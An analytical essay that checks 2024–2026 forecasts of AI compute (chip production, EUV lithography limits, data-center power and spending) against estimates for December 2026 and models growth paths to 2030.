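*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes very rapid progress in AI over the following three years. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated how much hardware would be available in that scenario. The part about chip production does not depend on the rest of the story:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World total at year-end (million H100e) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
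| Made during the year (million H100e) | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Spending on AI data centers | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
| Power needed (gigawatts) | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

Dean assumed that packaging and HBM would let the total area of AI chips grow 1.65 times a year and that each unit of area would become 1.35 times as fast:

1.65 × 1.35 ≈ 2.2 times a year

Dean considered a shortage of logic wafers very unlikely before 2028, because AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre capacity in 2023. After 2027, Dean expected wafer supply to slow the growth of chip production from a factor of 1.65 a year to about 1.25.

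### EUV machines as a long-run ceiling

In a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimated how many AI chips the world could make if ASML's EUV lithography machines were the only limit on production. He expects these machines to become the main bottleneck by 2028 or 2029.

A gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of memory. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

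Passes per machine: 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 a year

Machines per gigawatt: 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this to 3.5. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 of the machines. ASML can make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by the end of the decade, which would bring the total to about 700:

700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year

ASML cannot expand quickly because few companies can make the parts. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, about 18 nearly perfect ones for each machine, and a factory in San Diego makes the light source. According to Patel, most of these suppliers do not yet believe that demand will grow as much as the AI labs expect.

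The 200-gigawatt figure is an upper limit for 2030 on these assumptions, not a prediction. It leaves no machines to make chips for phones and PCs, and it counts machines that ASML will ship too late in 2030 to produce much that year. But other assumptions make it too low. Patel ignores improvements in the machines' speed, and ASML reportedly said in July 2026 that it would expand capacity for 2028.

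The figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt is also questionable. At 225 kilowatts per rack, a gigawatt supports about 320,000 Rubin GPUs, or only about six per wafer. Some of the wafers are for CPUs and networking chips, and early yields are low. If each 3-nanometre wafer later produced twice as much, a gigawatt would take about 1.45 million passes and the ceiling would rise to about 285 gigawatts a year.

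### The forecasts against December 2026

Comparing these forecasts with the present requires a more recent world total. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold 20.2 million H100e by the end of 2025. They sold about 4.5 million of these in the last quarter of that year, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. If quarterly sales then kept growing at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, the total would be about 50 million in early December 2026 and 53 million at the end of the month. Using the 2.6-fold yearly growth in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives almost the same result.

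Power is harder to estimate. In September, Epoch AI's data center database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Scaling up the capacity it listed in late November to include the missing share gives about 34 gigawatts of IT power worldwide, or 45 gigawatts of facility power. If about three-quarters of this is in the United States, the US has roughly 25 gigawatts of IT power for AI. These figures are somewhat too high if the database's coverage has improved since September.

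The expected values below come from each forecast's growth rates or yearly figures. The starting point is Llama 3.1 in July 2024 for the largest training run and Colossus 1 in March 2025 for the leading system.

| Forecast | Made | Expected by now | Observed | Source of observed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: largest training run | August 2024 | 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP | about 1.5 × 10^27 | OpenAI's GPU count for GPT-6 Astra, assuming a 100-day run |
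| Epoch AI: US power for AI | August 2024 | about 10 GW | about 25 GW | Epoch AI, scaled up |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*: chips in leading system | April 2025 | 455,000 | about 580,000 | Epoch AI |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*: its hardware cost | April 2025 | $22 billion | $24–32 billion | Chip count and GB300 rack prices |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*: its power | April 2025 | about 1 GW | 1.25 GW (IT) | Epoch AI |
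| Dean: world total | April 2025 | 40 million H100e | about 50 million | Epoch AI, extended |
| Dean: world power for AI | April 2025 | 29 GW | about 45 GW | Epoch AI, scaled up |
| Dean: AI spending in 2026 | April 2025 | $600 billion | nearly $800 billion at five hyperscalers, not all for AI | Nvidia |
| Patel: EUV machines made in 2026 | March 2026 | about 70 | Too early to score | – |

The largest error was in the forecast for power. Epoch AI expected power to be the tightest limit and assumed it would grow 47% a year, but companies built two to three times that much. Dylan Patel estimated that the United States would add about 20 gigawatts in 2026 alone, so the 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI allowed for 2030 will probably be in place by 2027.

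The forecasters also misjudged which chip inputs would run short. Epoch AI and Dean both expected packaging and HBM to limit production while wafers stayed plentiful. They were right about HBM, but in January 2026 TSMC named its wafer supply as the main limit on AI, at least two years earlier than Dean had expected. The number of chips and their computing power still grew faster than Dean forecast. Most of the difference came in 2025, when Dean expected the world total to roughly double but it tripled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

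Dean's forecast for the leading lab was close. It assumed that the lab's computing power would grow by a factor of 3.4 a year from 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, which gives 1.6 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. If it tripled again in 2026, it would reach 5.7 gigawatts and would then need to grow only by a factor of 1.75 in 2027 to reach the 10 gigawatts that Dean predicted for the leading company.

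Dean correctly forecast that Rubin would arrive in late 2026 but overestimated its 16-bit speed, expecting six times the H100's. Rubin is four times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic and almost nine times as fast in 8-bit.

Individual projects have slipped by months while total capacity has arrived early, and this may happen again. In June 2026, Epoch AI's list of future record-holders included a Google site with 2 million H100e in October 2027, a site in Cedar Rapids with 3.5 million in November 2027 and Meta's Hyperion with 3.7 million in January 2028. The trend in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* implies about 2.7 million for January 2028, so the leading system could stay ahead of the trend even if some of these sites open several months late.

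### The outlook for 2027

Dean's forecast of 100 million H100e by the end of 2027 is now very likely to be met. If quarterly sales stopped growing after December 2026, the world total would still reach about 98 million by the end of 2027. If sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the total will pass 100 million in the third quarter of 2027.

In November 2026 Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, from about 70% to about 75%. It cited rising demand and better supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Growth of 75% would raise revenue from about $420 billion in fiscal 2027 to about $735 billion. Fiscal 2027 has an extra week, so growth over equal periods would be slightly higher.

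TrendForce's *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates* (2026) forecasts much faster growth for NVL72 racks alone, with shipments up more than 50% in 2027 and their value more than tripling to over $710 billion. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile because rack sales would have to rise from the equivalent of 54% of Nvidia's revenue to 97%, even though Nvidia also sells GPUs in ordinary servers. Rack values include parts from other companies, which explains some of the difference, but Nvidia's forecast is probably the safer guide to overall growth.

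Revenue is also a poor measure of how much more computing power buyers will get. Suppose Nvidia's partners sell 100 GB300 racks one year, then 50 GB300 racks and 100 Vera Rubin racks the next. A Vera Rubin rack costs twice as much and, in the November MLPerf tests, trained models 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast:

Racks: 150 ÷ 100 = 1.5 times as many

Revenue: (50 + 100 × 2) ÷ 100 = 2.5 times as much

Training capacity: (50 + 100 × 1.4) ÷ 100 = 1.9 times as much, or 2.4 times at the higher speed

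If more expensive memory raised every price by another 10%, revenue would grow 2.75 times and training capacity would not change. Rated 8-bit speed would grow fourfold, so totals in H100e will rise faster than revenue in 2027 even if training capacity does not.

Rubin Ultra will contribute little to these figures. TrendForce expects it to make up only a small share of 2027 shipments because its design was still not final in August. Most of its effect will therefore come in 2028.

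### Two paths to 2030

A simple model of continued growth starts with 50 million H100e at the end of 2026 and multiplies the total by either 2 or 2.5 each year. The higher multiple is close to the recent growth rate.

The model assumes that each H100e now needs about 1.1 kilowatts of facility power. This is the estimated 45 gigawatts divided by about 40 million H100e, a count that allows for chips companies have bought but not yet installed. The model then assumes that computing power per watt grows by a factor of 1.34 a year, the long-run rate for leading systems, and that each added gigawatt costs $60 billion, Jensen Huang's August 2026 figure for a complete data center.

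| Year | Total at 2x (million H100e) | Power (GW) | Cost that year | Total at 2.5x (million H100e) | Power (GW) | Cost that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50 | 55 | – | 50 | 55 | – |
| 2027 | 100 | 82 | $1.6 trillion | 125 | 103 | $2.9 trillion |
| 2028 | 200 | 122 | $2.4 trillion | 313 | 191 | $5.3 trillion |
| 2029 | 400 | 183 | $3.6 trillion | 781 | 357 | $9.9 trillion |
| 2030 | 800 | 273 | $5.4 trillion | 1,950 | 666 | $18.6 trillion |

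The slower path needs 27 gigawatts of new data centers in 2027, close to Brad Gerstner's guess of 25. The faster path needs 48, close to SemiAnalysis's forecast of more than 50.

The costs are the least certain part of the model. A Vera Rubin site costs about $29,000 per H100e. If performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, as it did for AI chips between 2023 and 2025, the cost in 2030 would be about $2.4 trillion on the slower path and $6.9 trillion on the faster one. Sustaining that rate of improvement would probably require chip designers and memory makers to accept much lower profit margins.

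If the slower path fails, the most likely cause is a shortage of money. The spending needed in 2027 would be within reach, since the five largest hyperscalers already expect to spend $1.3 trillion and neoclouds will add to that. Spending would then have to grow about 50% a year, and Epoch AI had projected that hyperscalers' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in 2026. If the labs' revenue stopped growing quickly, lenders and investors would have little reason to fund the shortfall. Power delays would slow growth but probably not stop it, because the 90 gigawatts of new capacity needed worldwide in 2030 is little more than four times what Patel expected the United States alone to add in 2026.

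Limits on chip production, electricity and money would stop the faster path at around the same time. It needs 309 gigawatts of new chips in 2030, which is more than Patel's ceiling of 200 and slightly more than the 285 that better wafer output might allow. Supplying the electricity would be just as hard, because the world would have to add more power in one year than the net 250 gigawatts of gas power that the United States added between 2000 and 2010. At $60 billion per gigawatt, the total cost would equal more than half of US economic output. All three limits could ease if chips improved much faster than the trend or if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

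Growth will probably stay near 2.5 times a year in 2027, because buyers have already ordered much of the hardware, and then fall to around 2 or below by the end of the decade. Even at the slower rate, there would be enough chips for Epoch AI's run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. At 35% utilization, that run would need about 33 million H100e for 100 days, or 4% of the world total in 2030. GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 GPUs are about 0.5% of today's total, so one lab would have to devote a share eight times as large to a single run.
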